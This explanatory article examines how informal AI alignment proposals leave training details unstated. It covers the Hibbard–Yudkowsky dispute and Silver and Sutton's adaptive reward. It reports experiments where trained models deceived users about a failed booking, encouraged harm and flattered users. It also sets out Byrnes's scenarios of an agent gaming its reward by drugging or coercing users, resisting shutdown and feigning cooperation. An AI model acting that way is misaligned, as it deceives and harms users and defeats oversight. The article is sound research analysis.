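# Missing Training Details in Informal AI Alignment Proposals, and How Critics Find Them

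## What a training procedure has to state

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. Researchers publish many of their ideas first as essays, forum posts or talks. A typical piece describes the finished system, for example as honest or open to correction by people, but has only a sentence or two on how to make it that way. An informal proposal is a plan for making an AI system safe that is set out in prose, without a full algorithm, dataset or experiment.

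Developers produce a modern AI system's behaviour through a training procedure rather than writing it by hand. The procedure is everything needed to produce the trained system: the starting model, the data, the loss or reward, the optimiser, the source and timing of feedback, and the stopping rule. Two procedures can fit the same informal proposal and still produce systems that behave very differently.

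### How training works

A language model is a large mathematical function that turns text into more text. Its response to a given input depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly its simple processing units influence one another, and training changes those weights.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes training in stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model. When the examples are text, the model usually learns to predict the next word. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens of thousands or more specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet an assistant. Post-training then adapts the base model, mostly by two methods.

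In supervised learning, every example comes with a target answer. The loss measures how far the model's output is from the target, and the optimiser is the algorithm that changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the loss. Reinforcement learning has no target answer. The model produces a reply, a rule called the reward function scores it, and the optimiser makes high-scoring replies more likely. The overseer is the person or system whose judgments supply the feedback, such as a paid annotator, a user or another AI model. For mathematics and programming, developers often use an automatic check of the answer. Commercial developers combine the two methods. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's sequence as a base model, then supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses, then reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources.

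People are too slow to score every reply, so developers usually collect human comparisons between pairs of replies and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which one people would prefer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, here with its notation slightly shortened:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

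Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a reply from the model $\pi$, and $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score. The second term penalizes $\pi$ for diverging from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The formula doesn't specify which prompts to use, whose comparisons train $r_\phi$, or the value of $\beta$.

A training procedure also has to state when training ends. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The tests are therefore part of the procedure, since different tests would lead to a different model.

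Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is getting a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Wang and colleagues write $r^*$ for what the developer wants and $\tilde r$ for the reward that training uses in its place. Reward hacking becomes possible when the two rank replies differently. Human raters often approve of an authoritative tone and tidy formatting, so a reward model trained on their choices scores those features highly whether or not the content is right. A checker that grades only final answers gives a lucky guess the same mark as a sound derivation. Early in training, $\tilde r$ and $r^*$ tend to rise together. Under strong optimisation, the model starts to produce kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, and on these $\tilde r$ can keep rising while $r^*$ falls.

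Even if the reward is right on every training example, that leaves open how the system will generalise, meaning what it will do in situations its training did not cover. If every training question is checkable, an assistant that is always honest will earn the same rewards as one that is honest only when someone can check.

Experiments support this. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a written statement of how the model should behave, before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models that then went through identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which statement the documents had discussed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training older versions of Anthropic's model Claude on cases close to a test of misbehaviour improved the score on that test but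 not on separate audits.

### One sentence, two assistants

Take an invented proposal, one sentence long: train an assistant to care about its users. Nobody can run that sentence. An engineer would first have to settle each item of the training procedure, and two research groups have run procedures that could pass for it. (Neither group was trying to build a caring assistant. Both wanted to find out what this sort of training does.)

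Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, rewarded a model whenever simulated users gave it a thumbs-up. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote the assistant's side of real conversations in a warmer style and trained models to imitate the result. Their earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives the dataset's size.

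| Item | The one-sentence proposal | Thumbs-up version (Williams and colleagues) | Warm-reply version (Ibrahim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Blank | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training | Five existing chat models, GPT-4o among them |
| Data | Blank | Conversations grown from about 128,000 opening situations | 3,667 message pairs from 1,617 conversations, with the replies rewritten |
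| Loss or reward | "Care", undefined | Thumbs up or thumbs down | Closeness to the warm reply |
| Optimiser | Blank | Repeated rounds of KTO, a method for learning from yes/no ratings | LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights (for GPT-4o, OpenAI's own fine-tuning service) |
| Source of feedback | Blank | A language model playing the user | None during training; the rewritten replies serve as the standard |
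| Timing of feedback | Blank | Within conversations one or two turns long | Fixed before training starts |
| Stopping rule | Blank | When the reward levels off | After two passes through the data, when measured warmth levels off |

The thumbs-up version began with a model that behaved almost entirely well. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they longed to do something harmful, and gave good ratings to replies that supported them. After training, the model encouraged drug use, theft and violence. In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the tool failed and the user could not see this. The trained model reported that the booking had gone through, or asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting reward harmful replies. The model identified those users from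 cues in their background and behaved properly with the rest. All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided which of them would reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often a real product would learn to behave this way.

The warm-reply version went wrong less dramatically. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on four sets of factual and medical questions and found that warm training raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.43 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, "10 to 30" points.) The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that one small model did worse on one test. As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on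 the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The resulting changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so the warmth probably caused the extra errors, rather than the fine-tuning itself.

A defender of the one-sentence proposal will object that neither of these is caring. That seems right, but the proposal as written allows both. The objection is the start of a better proposal, because anyone who makes it is committed to a reward that gives lying about a booking a low score.

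In April 2025 OpenAI publicly released something close to the thumbs-up version, an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour, so the problem can't be attributed to the ratings alone. The tests before release had mostly looked good, although some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. A proposal can therefore name all its rewards and still omit how much each one counts.

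### Which blanks matter

A proposal is underspecified when its safety claim depends on a choice in the training procedure that the proposal leaves open. A critic can check for this by filling in the missing detail in two ways that a competent engineer might choose, and seeing whether the claim holds in both cases. A two-page post usually doesn't need to state the learning rate (the size of the optimiser's steps).

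By that check, the optimiser looks fairly harmless in the thumbs-up case. Williams and colleagues saw similar results in preliminary runs with a different training method, and they identified imperfect feedback as the root cause. Changing the reward does make a difference, because the incentive to lie about a failed booking goes away if the rating comes from someone who can see that it failed, instead of from users rating instantly.

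The starting model is harder to classify. Warm training hurt accuracy in all five models that Ibrahim and colleagues tried, so the choice of model mattered little for that result. But in the experiment by Li and colleagues, two models that differed only in what they were trained on before fine-tuning ended up with different values. An author who claims that a procedure will give a model good values therefore has to state the starting model, while one who claims only that it will make a model politer can probably leave it out.

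Sometimes a proposal omits the detail it most depends on. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, begins with a plan to train an agent by reinforcement learning in an environment where honesty, cooperation and corrigibility (acceptance of correction by people) "are incentivized", and then to inspect the result for deception. The plan doesn't specify which environment would do this. Hubinger, who was describing other people's ideas as well as analysing them, says that whether the training objective is good depends on the choice of environment. The plan as written allows several outcomes. An environment that rewards following human instructions may produce agents that accept correction, or agents that follow instructions because this helps them acquire resources. One that rewards cooperation may produce agents that cooperate with each other and not with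 people.

### The other meaning of "underspecified"

Machine-learning researchers use the same word for something else. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, start from a pipeline that someone has already built and can run. It picks a predictor $f$ (a trained model that maps inputs to answers) with a low expected loss on the training distribution $P$:

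$$\mathcal{R}_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right]$$

A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about equally low loss. These predictors score about the same on held-out data from the same source as the training data, but they may behave very differently when people use them elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues looked for this in working systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They retrained models while varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. In every application they examined, the retrained models scored about the same on ordinary tests but differently on stress tests, each of which probes one particular kind of behaviour.

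An informal proposal is underspecified because its author has not written the procedure down. D'Amour and colleagues use the word for a different problem, in which the data and the tests do not settle which model a pipeline produces, even if every line of the pipeline is written down. Filling in the whole table above would fix only the first problem. They also conclude that choices made for convenience, including the schedule of step sizes, can determine how a model behaves in use even when test scores do not change. A missing learning rate is therefore harmless only until someone finds a claim that depends on it. Nobody has checked most essays for such claims, and the reward is still the better place to start.

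### Where proposals appear

Early proposals often went out on mailing lists, where critics replied by email to all the subscribers. Much of the discussion later moved to LessWrong, a community site founded by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2009. Readers there vote posts and comments up or down, and votes count for more when they come from users with a higher score, called karma. The site encourages people to treat an upvote as "I want to see more of this". Comments also have a separate vote for agreement, so an awkward question can score well even among readers who disagree with it. Authors with enough karma can delete comments on their own posts and ban commenters from them. Moderators screen newcomers, and the software limits how often heavily downvoted users can post. Since March 2026 LessWrong has also required authors to put AI-written passages in labelled blocks, partly because such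 passages can express more confidence in a claim than the author has, which readers may discover when they ask about it.

The Alignment Forum is a smaller site for alignment research, run by the LessWrong team. It opened in October 2018. The EA Forum's entry on the site quotes its founders, who preferred a forum to a journal or conference because they expected faster and more comprehensive peer review. The forum had about 50 to 100 members in 2021, according to its page of answers *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* Members can post and comment without prior review, and can promote other people's work from LessWrong to the forum. Anyone else can submit a post for review, which may take a few days. Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, where the wider community can respond.

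Other proposals come out as preprints, which authors post online before journal review, or as talks with a few minutes for questions. The same text can appear in more than one form, as Hubinger's overview did when it went from an Alignment Forum post to a preprint. Formal review is recent, and the Alignment Journal began inviting selected papers only in 2026. Neither LessWrong nor the Alignment Forum requires posts to state a reward function, so if an author leaves it out, a reader has to notice and ask.

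## Learning the reward from labelled examples: the Hibbard–Yudkowsky dispute

Readers on mailing lists were asking for missing details before either forum existed. In one well-preserved case, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed teaching machines to value human happiness. Yudkowsky criticized the plan in 2003, 2006 and 2008. Hibbard defended it, revised part of it, and published the correspondence on his website.

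### The plan of 2001

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, began by rejecting rules. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid robots to harm people, but Hibbard thought all such laws were ambiguous, and he worried about a machine that would search them for loopholes like a lawyer. He wanted machines to have emotions that guide their learning, chiefly an unconditional love for all humans. His method had three steps:

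1. Train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their basic values, so that happy people act as a reward and unhappy people as a penalty.
3. Have these machines learn to predict people's future happiness, and use the predictions as values too.

Hibbard gave no equations. In present-day notation, and leaving out the predictions, the plan looks roughly like this:

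$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)\qquad\text{then}\qquad \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t h_{\hat\theta}(x_t)\Big]$$

Each $x_i$ is a recording of a person, and $y_i$ is its label, happy or unhappy. Supervised learning finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that make the recogniser $h$ match the labels as closely as possible. Those weights then stay fixed, and the more powerful learner $\pi$ acts to get high scores from the recogniser on later observations $x_t$. A modern reward model does a similar job, but Hibbard's plan lacks the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model, and later feedback can't correct the recogniser because it is hard-wired.

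Hibbard did foresee some failures. He saw that a machine maximising average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he took as his model a mother who values each child and gives most attention where it is needed, but he didn't express her love as a formula. He also wanted machines to have no values that served their own interests.

### What the plan leaves out

The column doesn't name a learning algorithm or describe the training examples. It also doesn't specify how to combine the scores of billions of people, or how to weigh a smile today against predicted happiness next year. A competent engineer could make a reasonable attempt at filling in most of these details.

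The labels are harder because the recogniser learns from recordings of people as they are now, while the machine that uses it may later be able to make things that nobody has ever recorded. The recogniser will score those things even though nobody can have labelled examples of them. Suppose two engineers each build a recogniser that is right about every recording, but the first gives a low score to a microscopic sculpture of a smiling face and the second gives it a high score. Both fit Hibbard's text, but his safety claim fails for the second, so the proposal is underspecified.

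### 2003: a rule exact enough to attack

Hibbard made the first complaint about missing details. His *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (9 May 2003) criticised the design guidelines of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked. The guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. The institute also defined friendliness in terms that only an AI with a deep understanding of most humans could apply. Hibbard pointed out that this left the AI with no stated values to guide its learning until it became superintelligent.

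Yudkowsky conceded this in his reply of 10 May 2003, calling his design "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that no theory of friendly AI would be finished until it specified how to teach the AI. He thought a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information, and computations the AI can perform.

Hibbard thought that his plan, unlike the institute's, had simple starting values that learning would enrich. On 11 May 2003 he wrote that a baby first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and later attaches a much richer set of values to her. By 26 May he was saying that current or near-future software for recognising emotions could supply the starting values.

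The argument had meanwhile turned to regulation, and Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific rule in enough detail to enforce. In a message of 29 May 2003, Hibbard proposed that any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps $10^{15}$ operations per second, must have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. Human behaviour experts would use supervised learning to train an algorithm to measure happiness from faces, voices and body language. The experts would therefore supply the labels, a detail Hibbard had not specified in his 2001 column.

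Yudkowsky replied less than two hours later (29 May 2003) with a counterexample in which everyone follows the procedure exactly and the result is still bad. He wrote that a euphoria drug would satisfy the rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work well as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight. After almost three weeks of general claims from both sides, the demand for an enforceable rule had given Yudkowsky something definite to test.

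Hibbard replied the next day (30 May 2003) that an intelligent mind looks at long-term effects, so it would connect happiness with family, food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He said that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but his model of the world had never led him to consider replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. But Hibbard had many motives besides wanting to hear that sound, and his rule gave the machine only one to start with. His stronger point was that Yudkowsky's objection would apply to any value defined by things a machine can observe, and that the institute's guidelines escaped it only because they left their value words undefined.

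### June 2006: three defences

In June 2006 Yudkowsky asked several mailing lists for comments on a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the draft he quoted Hibbard's 2001 passage as an example of technical failure. He described a neural network that the US Army had supposedly trained to spot tanks but that had learned something else, and then asked whether Hibbard's machine would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard raised three objections in a message on 5 June, and Yudkowsky answered each of them on 6 June.

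Hibbard first objected that he had never proposed using the army's kind of neural network. Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard had not shown any algorithm that avoided the problem, or warned his readers about it. He thought the problem was general to supervised learning, and that an author who hasn't named an algorithm can always claim that the real one will lack whatever fault a critic finds. Yudkowsky seems right that it was up to Hibbard to take the next step, although he had supported his general claim with only one story. Hibbard returned to the point on 15 June, writing that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem, which many algorithms might solve, and that his argument hadn't required him to choose one. This works as a defence of his broad thesis that safety should come from a machine's motives and not from rules, but it doesn't support the claim that this particular method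 will produce love for all humans.

Hibbard's next defence was that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation. By the time anyone can build a superintelligence, Hibbard wrote, software will recognise human expressions better than people do, and tiny smiley faces won't fool it. Yudkowsky answered that "fooled" is the wrong word, because the machine is its code and has no option to reject that code if the results look silly. He argued that a young machine can't fill the galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody gives it the feedback that these don't count. Once it can, a vast number of tiny smiles outweighs the programmers' frowns. Yudkowsky added that, by Hibbard's standard, he could claim that friendly AI requires only a computer program and call the choice of program an implementation issue.

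Hibbard's defence also changed the proposal. In 2001 he proposed that "relatively simple machines" learn to recognise happiness, but his defence relied on a recogniser that outperforms every human. Its designers would need a way to check it on cases that people judge badly, and Hibbard didn't offer one.

Hibbard's last objection was that newer papers had replaced the idea. In 2004 he had proposed two parallel sets of learning processes. One set learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. The other learns how to act, and is rewarded for happiness as the recognising processes define it at the time. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He wrote a few days later that the machine could build tiny speakers that chirp approval and count those as human agreement.

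Continued learning would let people correct the recogniser after the machine starts work, which the 2001 plan ruled out. But the new design is circular, because the recogniser determines who counts as human, and those humans' agreement then trains the recogniser. A mistake about who is human would therefore also corrupt the feedback meant to fix it.

Yudkowsky kept the old quotation, partly because no paragraph in the newer papers would make as much sense to an outside reader. He also thought it fair to hold an author to a peer-reviewed journal article (in the text, Hibbard calls it a column, condensed from a book draft). He offered to add a footnote about the revision and a link to Hibbard's response, and he asked which of the old ideas Hibbard was giving up. On 7 June 2006, Hibbard replied that he no longer supported hard-wired recognition but still supported reinforcement learning with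 long-term human happiness as the basic value. Later that month he wrote that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 article.

### Intelligence or friendliness?

In the same message, Hibbard countered that Yudkowsky's scenario shifted from a failure of intelligence, such as a network that can't find tanks, to a failure of friendliness, such as a superintelligence that harms people. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he objected more sharply that the machine was supposed to be clever enough to control the galaxy, yet too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a person.

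If Yudkowsky had to rely on an example, Hibbard wanted him to choose a strong one, and he listed six conditions for it:

- The machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning as people change.
- It scores dead people as maximally unhappy, so that it gains nothing by killing unhappy ones.
- It combines people's happiness in a way that doesn't reward changing their number.
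- It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness.
- It models what makes each person happy in the long term.
- It models how people affect one another's happiness.

Within a day, Robin Lee Powell, another subscriber, offered a counterexample in which the machine finds the pleasure centres in people's brains and leaves them switched on. Hibbard replied on 8 June 2006 that most people wouldn't recognise this as long-term life satisfaction, which involves love, meaningful work and an active life, and that the machine would classify it the same way. Powell answered that he would leave people's brains alone because he cared about what they said they wanted, whereas the machine would aim only to make them happy. Hibbard thought that what people say is part of how they express their emotions. By then the reward was "expression of long-term life satisfaction", which was a better target than a smile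 but much harder to label.

Yudkowsky's message of 12 June 2006 answered the counter-charge by separating two abilities. To discriminate between two pictures is to notice that they differ, and any computer can do this by comparing the pixels. To classify them is to put them into the groups that someone wants, and the pictures alone don't contain that information. He gave a toy example, which this table condenses:

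| Item | Label in training | Grouping the designer wants | Another grouping that fits the training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dogs, cats, boats | No | No | No |
| Galaxies, nanofactories | None | No | No |
| Tiny smiley faces | None | No | Yes |

Both groupings agree with every label the system received. Analyzing the new items with more computing power can't identify the right grouping, because the items contain no information about what the designer wants. This is underspecification as D'Amour and colleagues later defined it.

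Hibbard's last message in the exchange (15 June 2006) appealed to consensus. He argued that people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them. But someone has to build that reward, and it needs its own way of telling human agreement from chirping speakers.

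Hibbard's counter-charge is stronger against the smiley-face example than against the argument behind it. In the 2001 plan, the powerful learner $\pi$ acquires knowledge of the world, but the fixed recogniser $h_{\hat\theta}$ provides the score. The learner can distinguish smiley faces from people and still make as many smiley faces as possible, because they score highly. Hibbard had himself accepted the premise of this argument in May 2003, when he wrote in reply to a different objection that "Values and intelligence are independent."

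### "Magical Categories"

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in August 2008 with a blog post, *Magical Categories*. The title is his name for the fallacy of believing that a network trained on some examples labelled with a simple word, such as "happy" or "good", will behave in all the ways the designer wants.

The post adds a calculation. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images. A concept divides the images into those that belong and those that don't, which gives $2^{2^{65536}}$ possible concepts. Each new labelled image rules out half of the concepts that remain, so after $n$ labels the number left is

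$$2^{\,2^{65536}-n}$$

No realistic $n$ reduces this number much. A system that learns anything must therefore favour some concepts over others before it sees the data, a tendency that researchers call inductive bias. Yudkowsky worried that this bias might not match the designer's intentions. The arithmetic correctly shows that wrong concepts are available, but not how likely a real system is to choose one. That depends on the system's bias, which nobody can determine by counting concepts.

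He also argued that people underestimate how much judgment goes into their own categories. New technology creates cases that no old example covers. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, for example, wouldn't teach a machine whether switching off life support is murder. A molecular smiley face seems obviously the wrong answer to designers because they know what they wanted.

Yudkowsky then supposed that the recogniser was perfect and labelled every human expression exactly as Hibbard would. He argued that while the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, but once it was powerful, it would fix a human face into a permanent smile and start making copies. This is a better argument than the one about smiley faces because it doesn't require the recogniser to misjudge any human face. It is also less fair to the plan, because Hibbard had asked for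 happiness, judged from voices and body language as well as faces, and had included predictions of future happiness. The 2006 exchange had quoted the sentences about prediction, but the 2008 post left them out and was mostly about smiles.

The post was rude about Hibbard's competence, and a reader complained that the belittling tone made it harder for everyone to think clearly. Another reader agreed with the general point but called the smiley faces one of the worst possible examples, and suggested instead an AI that drugs the water supply and makes everyone truly content in a highly undesirable way. That example would have avoided most of the quarrel about whether a superintelligence can recognise a face, and it resembles the euphoria drug Yudkowsky had mentioned in 2003.

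### The tank story

Yudkowsky relied on the army story in 2006 and 2008. In the version he told in the post, researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 100 of empty forest, and trained a network on half of each. It classified the rest perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of the tanks. He warned readers that he had never found an original source and that the story might not be true.

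The tank story probably isn't true. The writer Gwern Branwen searched for a source for years, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 that disagree on almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, the decade ranges from the 1960s to the 1990s, and the network detects clouds, shadows or differences in how the film was developed. None of the versions leads back to a report by anyone involved.

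In the early 1960s Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, at Philco-Ford, did build a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A related report from 1962 describes a processing step that removes overall brightness, so this system may have been unable to make the famous mistake. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered attending a talk in Los Angeles at about that time on a network that detected tanks, and suggesting afterwards that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen guesses that people repeated Fredkin's untested suggestion until it was reported as a result, which would make it the origin of the best-known failure in the dispute.

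Hibbard missed this. In June 2006 he accepted the story as a real army experiment and argued only about whether it applied to him.

The weakness the story illustrates is real, but usually milder than in the story. Branwen cites a 2011 study in which Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a program to recognise cars in one collection of photographs and tested it on another. Its accuracy fell from 57% to 36%. Examples like this support Yudkowsky's claim that success in training doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, but not the idea that a system with a perfect test record has typically learned something useless.

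### Hibbard's later papers

Hibbard's proposal changed in his later formal papers. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the agent first infers a model of its environment from what it observes, then calculates utility (the number it tries to maximise) from that model. A photograph of a smiling crowd held up to the camera would then add no utility if the agent's model contained a photograph and no crowd. His book-length *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) covers learning human values more broadly and discusses possible inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition.

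This version drops the hard-wired recogniser of faces and voices. Unlike the 2001 plan, it deals with a machine that deceives its own senses. But someone still has to specify which parts of the agent's model are people and what counts as their values, so the old problem with labels partly returns as a problem with specifications.

### What language models changed

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote one of the early comments under *Magical Categories*. He agreed that maximising happy faces was a bad goal, too shallow to capture what the designer meant. But he thought a superintelligent machine must be able to form deep and reliable abstractions about the world. Such a machine might fill the world with happy faces if that were its goal, he argued, but not because it had confused faces with happy people.

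A later commenter, RobbBB, replied with an essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, which argues that a superintelligence may understand human values perfectly without having been built to act on them. Its designers have to set its goals before it understands those values well. His opponent in the thread thought there was no cause for alarm, because a machine too stupid to work out morality would be too stupid to be a menace, and a cleverer one could learn it. RobbBB answered that the machine must also be motivated to act on what it learns, and that nobody knew how to program this motivation.

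About sixteen years after the post, commenters returned to the question, now with language models to test. One argued that the simple words had worked after all. The post had ridiculed the idea of training a network to play chess from winning and losing games, and the leading chess program, Stockfish, now uses a neural network (though it learns from board positions, not sequences of moves). The same commenter asked a language model about the molecular smiley face, and it answered correctly. This counts against the post, because Yudkowsky had written that the real problem was communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good". Language models have learned a great many such boundaries from human text and ratings, despite the vast number of wrong concepts they could have learned instead.

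Another commenter replied that a model trained to give answers that people rate highly would say the right thing about smiley faces whether or not it cared about happiness. Others objected that such models may not be pursuing ratings at all, and that "answers people rate highly" is also a complicated human category, which the models have evidently learned. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that a model recognises the category, but weak evidence about what it will do when a bad action scores better. The thumbs-up experiment by Williams and colleagues is more informative about the model's behaviour in that situation, because their model could tell which users would reward harmful replies and used this to score better.

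An engineer running Hibbard's 2001 plan today could use a language model as the fixed recogniser. It would judge ordinary scenes well and probably reject the mannequins and the smiley faces. But the powerful learner would search for whatever scores highest, including things unlike anything in the recogniser's training data, where its scores are least reliable. In another LessWrong thread, a commenter who thought Yudkowsky had been wrong about what machines can learn still agreed that Hibbard's approach would fail. The other side in that thread suggested that the recogniser would be more likely to learn what looks happy to the people labelling the examples than to learn smiley faces, because labellers make mistakes and that concept would match their labels best.

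## Proposals that leave the reward function unwritten

Hibbard at least named the one thing his machines would value. In 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a reward that would change with each user's request. Silver led the development of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and Sutton shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), a preprint of a book chapter, explains in two paragraphs how users would steer this reward. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes soon replied that this plan would produce a dangerous agent.

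### A reward that adapts to its user

Silver and Sutton expect that learning mainly from human text and ratings will limit what AI systems can do. An expert who rates a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it will mark down good advice if they don't see its value. Silver and Sutton would rather train agents over months or years on the consequences of their actions, using measurements such as resting heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. A person's report also counts if it describes a consequence, such as whether a cake tasted good.

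They raise one problem themselves: an agent that maximises a single measurement isn't a general assistant that users can direct. Their answer is a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and puts out one number, the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might return some function of heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. If the user wants help learning Spanish, it could return exam results. Users would also report how satisfied they are, and this feedback would fine-tune the network. Silver and Sutton call the arrangement bi-level optimisation. They give no equations, but it looks roughly like this:

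$$\max_\phi\ U(\pi_\phi)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \pi_\phi=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(x_t,g)\Big]$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, $x_t$ is what the agent observes at time $t$, and $r_\phi$ is the reward network with weights $\phi$. The agent $\pi_\phi$ learns to maximize that reward, while an outer process adjusts $\phi$ to raise $U$, the user's satisfaction. In practice the two processes would run at the same time. A footnote allows another reading, in which human feedback is the agent's overall objective and the network's reward is a means of reaching it.

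Silver and Sutton also argue that the design has a safety benefit, because trial and error can often correct a bad reward. They give the example of the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical machine that turns everything into paperclips, and say that signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that a safe transition needs more research.

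Whether the correction works depends on $U$, which the chapter leaves almost entirely open. One engineer might collect satisfaction through a thumbs-up button in the chat. Williams and colleagues trained a model on roughly that signal, and it learned to report failed bookings as successes. Another might ask users six months later, after they have sat the exam and tried to order dinner in Madrid. Late feedback would catch more deception, but it would arrive long after most of the agent's decisions. The proposal is underspecified because both designs fit the text, but the safety claim looks much weaker for the first.

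### The demand for source code

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that agents of this kind, rather than language models, are the likely route to very powerful AI, and he works full-time on how to align them. He sees the technical problem as working out what source code to write and what training environments to use to make a system care about a particular thing. He therefore quotes the passage on rewards and asks what the code would be. He urges Silver to publish pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-plain language) for the reward function, and promises that if someone would "write something down", he will explain how an agent could game it.

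A first attempt at the fitness reward might be

$$r = w_1\cdot\text{steps}+w_2\cdot\text{hours of sleep}-w_3\cdot\text{resting heart rate}$$

with user feedback setting the weights $w$. This formula is invented, but several of Byrnes's examples apply to it directly. An agent could take the user's step tracker and attach it to a paint shaker, which raises the first term. It could drug the user, which raises the second. A more powerful agent could force the user to exercise forever on pain of death, and stop anyone from switching it off. With five years to teach someone Spanish, an agent could copy itself to earn or steal money for tutors and research laboratories, or it could bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam.

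Feedback would deal with some of these examples better than others. A user who finds the tracker on a paint shaker will complain, and $w_1$ will fall, as Silver and Sutton intend. But a user who sleeps well because of a drug in the evening tea may have nothing to complain about, and the prisoner on the treadmill may not dare to complain. Byrnes makes this last point about feedback in general. An agent rewarded partly for good ratings can gain by forcing people to give them, and one rewarded partly for signs of happiness can gain by altering the people.

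Engineers already handle bad rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward or the environment, and try again. Byrnes thinks this works well today and will keep working for a while. He expects it to fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat its own shutdown as an obstacle, because the agent would then have reason to look cooperative until nobody can stop it. He doubts that early warning signs would help much, since engineers would probably suppress them by the same trial and error and think they had solved the problem.

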